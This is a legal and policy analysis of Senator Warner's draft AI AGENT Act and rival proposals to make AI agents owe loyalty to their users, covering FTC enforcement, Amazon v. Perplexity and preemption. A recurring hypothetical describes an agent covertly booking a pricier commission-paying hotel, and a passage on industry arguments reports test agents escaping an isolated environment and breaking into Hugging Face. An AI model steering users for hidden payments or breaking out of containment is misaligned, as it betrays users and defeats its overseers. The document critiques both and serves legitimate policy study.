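Warner's bill is mainly about competition. It would make large platforms let in other companies' agents, and it would impose duties on those agents in return. Rutgers law professor Goodman writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that independent agents could help people get past manipulative website designs and find better deals.

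The wording discussed here comes from the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released on June 29 to gather comments. The U.S. Senate's official record of the introduced bill, S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the same title, the same 25-page length and citations to the same statutes, so any changes were probably small. But even a few different words in a duty could matter.

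The draft regulates "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Its services may include shopping, social media, personal finance or AI. Anyone who operates or offers a custodial user agent counts as a provider, so a startup would owe the same duties as Google.

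An agent that deals only with small websites would owe no duties under the draft. Once a user authorizes it to use one large platform, the duties seem to apply elsewhere too, because they cover the user's "online interactions" and "financial accounts" generally. The definition of a provider also includes people who run an agent only for themselves. Read literally, the draft would require someone with an open-source agent on a home computer to register with the FTC before using a platform's official interface.

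A platform's own agent, such as Amazon's on Amazon, has the strongest conflict of interest. The draft allows the FTC to set special terms for these agents, but the example it gives is equal access for competing agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from someone other than the platform.

### The duties in section 3(g)

Under section 3(g) of the draft, a custodial user agent must:

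- take reasonable steps to protect the user's data
- not act in ways that benefit the agent to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- use the data only for the task the user has delegated, and never for advertising, profiling or sale
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
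- pass its authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission, and only if that agent owes the same duties.

Senator Mark Warner's office has described these duties in stronger terms than the draft uses. Its one-page summary (2026) calls for "fiduciary-like" behavior, and its press release *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as requiring agents "to act in the best interests of users". The draft itself doesn't use the words "fiduciary", "loyalty" or "best interest". It mostly forbids harming the user and does not expressly require the agent to look for the best option.

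If two equally good hotels both cost $190 and the agent always picks the one that pays its provider, the user loses nothing, so the provider has probably complied. Traditional fiduciary law would still treat a secret commission as a breach.

The draft's ban on waivers, by contrast, is stricter than the Advisers Act, which lets clients consent to conflicts. Neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" can limit the draft's duties, and terms of service that conflict with them cannot lower what a user may reasonably expect.

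But the draft doesn't require providers to disclose commissions. The record-keeping duty covers "actions taken on the user's behalf". That would include a booking but not necessarily the cheaper rooms the agent rejected or the payments behind its choice, so a user could ask for the records and still have no reason to suspect that a commission influenced the booking.

Commissions would remain legal. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office, providers could charge users fees, show ads that don't rely on tracking them, and potentially earn money from affiliate links if they don't put their own interests ahead of users'. The bill resembles Regulation Best Interest in this respect. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects the duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees.

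Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses among the user, seller, platform and provider when an agent does something the user never authorized.

### Registration, certification and penalties

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply. The agency or a private certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft doesn't specify whether the agent could use the interface in the meantime. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to find or develop ways of verifying an agent's identity and permissions, but doesn't require registered providers to use them.

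Certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the statutory duties and check providers periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless the FTC proved otherwise, which could be difficult without many test purchases or the provider's internal records.

A certificate's value depends on the tests behind it, and Greenwood's evaluation barely tested the agent with payments from sellers. The draft's rule on independence is also easy to satisfy. The FTC couldn't recognize a body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but a body funded equally by four large providers would satisfy the rule.

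The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices and would count each affected user separately. The maximum civil penalty for such a breach was $53,088 in 2025, so a practice that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost a provider about $531 million. Courts set the actual amount and consider the company's conduct and ability to pay, so real penalties would be far lower.

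The draft is less clear about who is responsible for a single bad booking. A provider must take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents compliant, and the draft treats the agents' violations as the provider's own if they form a pattern or practice. A provider with sensible safeguards might not be held responsible for an isolated breach. The FTC could also remove a provider from the register, which would cut its agents off from the platforms' interfaces.

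Users may complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. The omission looks deliberate, because another bill Warner announced the same day, on AI-generated sexual images, would let survivors sue. Under *Sandoval*, courts won't create that right themselves. The draft displaces only state laws inconsistent with it, so users could still sue under state consumer protection laws that allow it.

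### Does the ban reach the provider's own profit?

The clause closest to a duty of loyalty forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Taken literally, it forbids almost nothing, because the draft defines that agent as software, separate from the provider that earns the commissions.

The wording probably comes from Warner's ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, which would let people choose an outside service to manage their social media settings. The most recent version is the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025). One version before the U.S. Congress defined a "custodial third-party agent" as "an entity" that the user had authorized, which could be a for-profit company. The 2026 draft replaced the entity with software but seems to have kept the older idea that the agent can benefit.

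A court would probably avoid the literal reading, because judges are reluctant to treat a clause as meaningless. The draft also uses "custodial user agent" elsewhere in ways that only make sense for a person or company. For example, it lets a custodial user agent file a complaint with the FTC. The section-by-section summary also refers to an agent putting "its own" interests first. But a provider's lawyers could reply that Congress defined two terms and must have meant two different things.

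The generous reading covers a booking that benefits a partner if the provider benefits too, as when a hotel pays the provider a commission. It might not cover a booking where the agent favors a sister company and the provider itself earns nothing.

The bans on foreseeable harm and on defying a user's reasonable expectations limit the damage, because neither depends on who benefits. Overpaying for a room is a harm, and few users expect it. But the bans also cover honest mistakes, so courts or the FTC may narrow them. It would be safer to rewrite the loyalty clause to cover any benefit to the provider, its affiliates or anyone who pays them.

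### Agents that use the browser

Many agents use websites much as a person would, through the user's browser or with the user's password, so a website cannot tell them apart from the user. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the bill assumes agents will enter through a separate interface, and so doesn't address agents that control a browser.

The draft's duties may still apply to them. Section 3(g) covers every custodial user agent, and the definition doesn't mention an interface. But the definition refers to agents authorized to interact with platforms in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", and an agent that passes itself off as the user is arguably not transparent. If so, it would fall outside the definition and owe no duties, which would give providers a reason to hide their agents.

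Registration has a clearer gap. Providers must register before their agents use a platform's official interface, but not before their agents use the platform through a browser. A provider that the FTC had removed from the register could therefore keep running its agents through a browser. The FTC could still seek penalties, but it would have to persuade a court that the duties applied.

### The Stanford proposal

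Genasci Smith and colleagues published their proposal in August 2026 through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They want Congress to impose a fiduciary duty on both the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. The duty includes at least four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
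2. Don't steer users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that "materially undermine" their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that the law defines, such as financial services.

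This proposal avoids the main drafting problem in Warner's bill by explicitly covering benefits to the company and its partners. It also requires disclosure. But it would let users consent to data uses that Warner's bill forbids outright, and the word "materially" might allow small overcharges.

The proposal copies the structure of ERISA, under which a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company would owe loyalty while its agent carried out a task for the user, but not while it advertised its own subscription. This approach spares lawmakers from defining the technology, a task that caused the SEC much trouble in 2023. But it also invites disputes about whether a company was performing the function, and the Fifth Circuit read ERISA's definition as requiring a relationship of trust. A new statute would have to state that a single booking is enough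 to create the duty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, where the stakes are high, professionals already owe fiduciary duties, and courts have experience with similar obligations. But a first stage limited to health care and finance would not cover some of their best examples of disloyalty, which come from shopping and travel. In one, an agent books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

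They also don't expect lawsuits alone to enforce the duty, even if Congress let users sue, because users can't see most breaches and lose little from each one. They would require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, citing a costly partner hotel as an example. Reporting would help with mistakes a company is willing to admit, but a company that steers users on purpose is unlikely to report itself.

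### Voluntary promises, and rules in the states and Europe

Providers could also accept a duty of loyalty without waiting for Congress. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop with the GliaNet Alliance, which has a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. Participants discussed a "Loyal Agent" mark that consumers would recognize. They disagreed about whether a loyal agent should advance the user's interests or only avoid doing harm, and whether certification should have three levels or one. Consumer Reports or a new professional association might run the certification scheme. The organizers were still asking whether businesses and consumers wanted such a scheme.

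Greenwood suggests writing specific duties into the provider's contract, such as a promise not to let sellers' payments influence recommendations without disclosing it. Legal software suppliers already make similar commitments, often agreeing to act as a law firm's agent for limited purposes, because the firm's clients could lose attorney-client privilege if it shared files with an ordinary outside company. Greenwood concludes that consumer AI companies avoid such duties by choice. But law firms have a professional reason to demand these promises and can read the contracts, while most consumers can't tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one. A trusted mark might give consumers a reason to pay for loyalty.

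The Fifth Circuit's objection to the Labor Department's 2016 contract would not apply here, because no agency would be requiring the provider to sign.

State laws on AI mostly target narrow uses such as deepfakes and chatbot disclosures, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one focused on transparency and limited consumer rights. New York legislators considered a privacy bill in 2019 that would have made companies "data fiduciaries", but it did not pass.

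The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated large platforms from favoring their own services, but that ban doesn't cover payments from an unrelated hotel. EU consumer law comes closer because it requires companies that show search results to disclose payments for higher rankings. It is less clear how this disclosure rule applies to an agent that books a room without showing any results.

### A $220 room when an equal one costs $190

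Suppose a user asks an agent for a good hotel under $250. Two hotels match in location, quality and cancellation terms, but one costs $190 and the other costs $220 and pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, or $22. The agent books the $220 room through a large platform's official interface and mentions neither the commission nor the cheaper hotel.

| Rules | Has the provider breached them? | Who could act? |
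|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Yes, if a court treats the provider as the user's legal agent | The user |
| Existing FTC law | Possibly, if the provider misled users or hid the commission unfairly | The FTC |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Probably, at least if the agent does this regularly | The FTC |
| Stanford proposal | Yes on disclosure and probably on steering, once the duty covers travel | Depends on the statute Congress writes |
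| Voluntary contract | Yes, if it promised loyalty or disclosure | The user, or the FTC if the promise was deceptive |
| EU rule on paid rankings | Only if the agent's choice counts as showing search results | National consumer authorities |

The AI AGENT Act entry depends mainly on the bans on causing foreseeable harm and defying reasonable expectations. The agent has probably also breached the duty of care, because a prudent person wouldn't pay $30 more for nothing. The FTC could win on that duty without proving that the commission caused the agent's choice. The Stanford entry on steering is less certain because $30 on one booking may not be material.

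The user almost certainly won't sue. California charges at least $30 to file in small claims court, and the user would first have to learn that the $190 room existed. Terms of service also often rule out class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free, and the Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract that ruled out class actions. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer quoted another judge's remark that almost no one sues for $30.

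The FTC is more likely to act, because it can add up losses across users. If the agent made 100,000 such bookings, users would have overpaid by $3 million and the provider would have earned $2.2 million. The FTC has pursued AI companies over less. DoNotPay, which had exaggerated the abilities of its "robot lawyer", settled for $193,000. But DoNotPay made its claims in public, where anyone could check them. To find the hotel scheme, the FTC would need a tip from inside the company, the provider's records or a large set of test bookings.

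The hotel that charges $190 has more reason to complain than any user, because it lost a whole booking. It may also notice that one agent rarely sends it guests. The June draft would require the FTC to set up a complaint procedure for users, large platforms and agents, but not for the businesses that lose sales when an agent is disloyal.

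## Who would resist an AI loyalty duty, and who would decide its fate?

The AI AGENT Act would let independent AI agents into large platforms and, in return, forbid the agents to benefit at their users' expense. Many companies would gain from one of these provisions and lose from the other, so supporters and opponents are less clearly divided than they were in the fight over financial advice. The FTC can already act against some steering, but the President can now dismiss its commissioners. Courts have also begun to decide who may act for a consumer online. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon.

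### Who gains and who loses

A company's interest in the bill depends largely on whether it runs a platform, an agent or both:

| Group | If platforms must admit outside agents | If agents owe users loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with their own agents | Lose some control over customers, and some advertising | Lose income if the duty binds their own agents, but gain an advantage if it binds only rivals |
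| Independent agent companies | Gain access that platforms may now refuse | Lose commissions that cost users money, and take on liability |
| Advertisers | Reach fewer shoppers directly | Lose some of the influence they can buy |
| Retailers with good prices and small advertising budgets | May reach more customers | Gain sales that now go to paying rivals |
| Consumers | Have more agents to choose from | Make better purchases, perhaps for higher subscription fees |

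Amazon has a lot to lose from open access. It took in about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and outside agents can bypass the ads and sponsored listings that bring in much of this money. If agents reduced its advertising revenue by even 5%, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year, roughly 200 times what five leading opponents of the Labor Department's rule spent on all their lobbying in 2015.

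Whether a loyalty duty would hurt Amazon is less clear, because readers of the bill disagree about whom it covers. Goodman reads it as requiring Alexa to act in the customer's interests when used to shop on Amazon. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the bill rests on the assumption that consumers will get their agents from another company. If only outside agents owed the duties, a platform could support strict ones because the burden would fall on its rivals.

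Perplexity, an independent agent company, has said that users have "the right to choose their own AI" and has criticized the "pervasive advertising" on Amazon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that argues this way would find it awkward to oppose a duty of loyalty, though it might still object to the penalties and the ban on using customers' data for advertising.

Advertisers would try to adapt. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to aim their persuasion at agents instead of people, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate legitimate persuasion from interference. A loyalty duty would mainly stop sellers from paying an agent's provider for a better recommendation. It would do little to stop them from rewriting product descriptions to appeal to the agent.

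### What the industry has said so far

Trade groups appear to have said little in public about the AI AGENT Act itself. The bill was introduced only 22 days after Senator Mark Warner's office released a draft for comment, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Companies have little reason to spend money attacking a bill that may lapse without their opposition.

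Their views on a related bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, are easier to find. The bill aims to stop the largest platforms from disadvantaging businesses that compete with them. In June 2026 a group of organizations and individuals urged senators to reject it. They argued in *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, that most of the conduct the bill restricts helps competition, and that the EU law it imitates, the Digital Markets Act, has harmed consumers and businesses. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, supported the bill because it expected more competition to give consumers "more meaningful options".

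Those letters concern a different bill, which covers competition between businesses rather than agents' loyalty to users. They still suggest where opponents would begin, because Warner's bill would also make large platforms deal with competitors on equal terms. Goodman describes it as following the same EU law, whose access rules have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. An earlier version of the competition bill cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but never got a vote in the full Senate.

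Security is platforms' best public argument. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident when announcing the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the incident also raises the question of how far mandatory access would expose platforms to attack.

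Companies could use this argument as the brokerage industry used its argument about small savers, because it describes a real danger to the public and also serves their interests. It is a good reason to require security checks before an agent enters a platform, but it has no bearing on whether a provider should be able to take a commission for booking a more expensive room.

### What the FTC can do under existing law

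The FTC can already pursue some disloyal agents under existing law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, though not by banks. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. A provider deceives its users if it promises that payments won't influence its recommendations and then lets them do so.

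A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The $220 hotel room might meet this test too, because the user never saw the equivalent $190 room and the FTC can treat a small loss to many people as substantial.

The FTC's remedies are weaker. It generally can't seek a fine for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency can't recover customers' money through its usual route to federal court. The FTC can still seek refunds more slowly, by first winning an administrative case and then showing a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A provider that had earned $2.2 million from 100,000 overpriced bookings might have to stop but pay nothing back. The AI AGENT Act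 would make fines possible.

The FTC could write its own rule on steering, but the procedure is long and courts enforce it strictly. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit vacated the agency's "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions because the FTC had skipped a required early economic analysis.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI companies. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, objected that a company could face scrutiny whenever undisclosed design choices shaped what its AI told people. It was worried about scrutiny of safety features, such as refusing to help with crimes. But a hidden instruction to favor a sponsor is also an undisclosed design choice, and a much harder one to defend. So although the draft concerns a different problem, it might help the FTC act against this kind of steering.

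NetChoice also wanted the FTC to hold responsible the company that offers a product to the public, rather than the one that trained the underlying model. This is a reasonable objection to the Stanford proposal, which would bind both companies, because a lab that licenses its model may never learn what instructions a customer has given the model. But a company such as OpenAI would still be responsible when it offers its own model directly to consumers.

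### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025, although the FTC Act allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire members of independent agencies. Goodman expects the ruling to make the FTC more politicized.

Goodman thinks the AI AGENT Act may rely too much on commissioners' independence, especially in its registration system. A president who can dismiss commissioners could press them to deregister a company that had offended the White House, or to keep a friendly one registered.

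The ruling may make less difference to ordinary enforcement. The SEC was formally independent, yet it dropped its proposal on conflicts of interest in software after an election led to a new majority of commissioners. A president could also tell the FTC to enforce a loyalty duty vigorously. But a duty that Congress writes into a statute would survive a change of government better than the SEC's proposal or the Labor Department's rules did, because an agency can neglect a statute but can't withdraw it.

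### One agent, several regulators

Suppose a user asks one agent to book a hotel, find a better bank account and decide what to do with $200,000 in a workplace retirement plan. Several regulators could have a say:

| Task | Who could act | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | FTC and state attorneys general | Bans on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Choose the bank account | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the FTC if the provider isn't a bank | The same bans, plus one on abusive practices |
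| Recommend securities | SEC, or a state for smaller advisers | Fiduciary duty or best interest, if the provider is an adviser or broker |
| Recommend leaving the workplace plan | Labor Department, possibly alongside the SEC | ERISA, if the advice meets the five-part test |
| Choose an indexed annuity | State insurance commissioner | State rules on annuity sales |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, has the power closest to a duty of loyalty. It can act against "abusive" conduct, which can include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. That description fits steering well, but the CFPB covers only financial products and services.

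The Labor Department's five-part test might fit an AI agent better than it fits a salesperson, because an agent that reviews a worker's plan every month gives advice on a regular basis. The provider would probably argue that it and the worker had no mutual understanding that the advice would be a primary basis for decisions, and terms of service that tell users not to rely on the output would support that argument. If the advice still met the test, the provider could not take a commission, because the department's exemption excludes fully automated advice.

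Warner's bill would add another layer of regulation. It covers large personal finance platforms, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, and would have the FTC write access rules for particular sectors. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Warner has separately asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services. A provider could therefore answer to several agencies for the same agent, much as a broker with an insurance license does now.

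### Washington's effort to override state AI laws

The SEC declined to override state standards for brokers, which left Massachusetts free to make brokers fiduciaries. The push to preempt state AI laws has started earlier, apparently before any state has adopted a general loyalty duty for AI agents.

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that such laws make companies deceive people. The order also provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

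NetChoice wants a national standard that overrides the states, but it explains in its comments why the FTC probably can't create one. Section 5 has no preemption clause, a policy statement lacks the force of law, and courts no longer defer to an agency's view of its own powers. A company that relied on the statement would have no real defense against a state attorney general. NetChoice has an interest in persuading Congress to act, but its legal points are sound.

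The theory would not apply to most loyalty duties anyway, because a state that made a provider disclose a commission, or stopped it from hiding a cheaper room, would be requiring it to tell users more of the truth.

A federal statute is a greater threat to state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the government block some unsafe models. They had not published its text. The duty of care concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but a broadly written override could also prevent states from regulating how an agent chooses a hotel.

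Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, chairs the committee that holds Warner's bill, which gives him considerable power to keep it from getting a vote. He earlier introduced legislation to stop the SEC's proposal on conflicts of interest in software.

A state can narrow a law before a court rules on it, as Colorado did with its 2024 AI Act. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department sought to join the case two weeks later. As NetChoice points out, the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and avoided the preemption theory. In May, Colorado replaced the act with its narrower law. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but it can't explain the whole retreat because legislators had already postponed the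 act in 2025.

### Must a consumer's representative be a fiduciary?

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". In October 2024 the CFPB adopted an "open banking" rule that let budgeting apps, payment companies and other businesses collect this data from banks with the customer's permission, generally for free.

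Banks sued in Kentucky over the CFPB's open banking rule. In May 2025, the agency's new leadership asked the court to vacate the rule, but in July it asked to pause the case instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. The court has since barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that the challengers would probably show that it exceeded the agency's authority. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that an appeal is on hold while the agency revises the rule.

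The CFPB's revision of its open banking rule could make loyalty a condition of access to consumers' financial data. In August 2025, the agency asked in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* who can serve as a consumer's "representative". It is considering limiting the term to those who owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, this might reduce the number of companies that could collect data.

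The dispute over "representative" resembles the one over "fiduciary" in the Fifth Circuit. A representative arguably owes fiduciary duties because the word is listed with "agent" and "trustee", who both owe them, and courts often interpret a word in a list by the words beside it. But on that reading "representative" would add little to "agent", and Congress could have written "fiduciary" if it had meant that.

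A fiduciary requirement would at first mostly prevent AI agents from getting bank data. Greenwood found that none of four leading AI companies accepted a duty of loyalty in its consumer terms, so banks could refuse to share data with all four. A bank's own assistant would already have the data, so banks could support a strict loyalty standard to exclude competitors. Over time, though, the standard might persuade AI companies to accept the duty in exchange for access to the data.

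The CFPB sent a new open-banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Experts expected another lawsuit, from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on what the proposal let banks charge for access to customer data (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

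### May a platform shut out a user's agent?

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

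On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from the store. According to Mondaq, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission.

The Ninth Circuit vacated Chesney's order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the court understood the technology:

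1. The browser on the user's computer retrieves a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends information about the page and the user's instructions to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the assistant what to do on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant can't break the law itself because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

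Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case continues in the trial court. The ruling covers only the two hacking laws, and Wilson Sonsini lists trespass and interference with business relationships among the claims that remain possible. The court added that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore try to forbid its customers from using outside agents, though Warner's bill would prevent such a ban.

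Both Perplexity and Amazon can argue from loyalty. Perplexity can say that shoppers need an agent with no interest in showing them the store's ads, and that if a platform can exclude such agents, shoppers will be left with the platform's own agent. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the court that letting websites police the tools people use to reach them would undermine competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the ACLU also opposed Amazon's reading of the law. Judge Milan Smith's opinion partly adopted this view, finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

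Amazon argues that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon could add that no statute clearly requires an outside agent to be loyal, and that its customers can't tell whether a rival store has paid for the agent's recommendation. Warner's bill would partly address that objection by making registered agents accept duties before they enter a site.

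The ruling could make it harder to hold providers responsible for disloyalty. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. A provider that does this can more easily argue that the user did the shopping and that the company never acted for anyone. But its servers still send the agent instructions on what to click, and a sponsor's payment could affect the purchase by changing those instructions.

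The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expected courts to look closely at what each provider does, because a provider that does enough may become the legally responsible party.

### Free speech claims

Providers would probably argue that a loyalty duty restricts their speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strongly indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. NetChoice now argues that ranking, filtering and refining an AI system's output are editorial decisions too. On this view, a ranked list of hotels expresses the provider's opinion of them, so a law that controls the ranking restricts the provider's speech.

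The free speech argument is stronger for advice than for purchases. Booking a room with someone else's money is conduct, and the law has long regulated how people do such things for others. The government can also ban misleading commercial speech and, within limits, require companies to disclose facts such as the size of a commission. Goodman thinks Warner's bill avoids the most serious free speech problems because it deals only with commerce. Life insurers also raised a free speech claim against the Labor Department's 2016 rule, but Judge Lynn in Dallas rejected it.

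This claim may also conflict with what providers argue in other cases. Perplexity won in the Ninth Circuit because the court treated its assistant as the user's tool. A company that describes its agent that way can't easily argue that the agent's choices express the company's views. *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and an agent that follows a shopper's instructions resembles those feeds more than it resembles a newspaper's front page.

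### How conditions differ from the adviser fight

Thousands of firms sell financial advice, while a handful of companies supply most of the leading AI models and agents. A regulator could therefore test every major agent on the same thousand purchases each month, which would be impossible with human brokers. But a few large companies can agree on a position and pay for lobbying more easily than thousands of small ones.

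Brokers and insurance agents work in every congressional district, and Texas chapters of their associations helped bring the cases that ended the Labor Department's rules. AI providers don't have a local sales force, so they would have to find similar allies among small merchants. Those merchants' interests are divided, because a loyalty duty would hurt the ones who pay for recommendations and help the ones who can't afford to.

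AI providers have only recently begun to earn money from sellers, whereas brokers had relied on commissions for generations before 2010. Providers so far have less of this income to defend, and many already charge subscriptions. But supporters of a duty have little evidence of harm to real customers, and the SEC's 2023 proposal had the same weakness.

Finally, large companies could end up on both sides. Investment advisers wanted stricter rules for brokers, but they had much less money than their opponents. In AI, a company that earns its money from subscriptions could gain from a ban on the commissions its rivals depend on, and a platform or bank might welcome duties that apply only to outsiders. Such companies could help pass a loyalty duty in Congress, but each would want it to cover its competitors and exempt its own agent.
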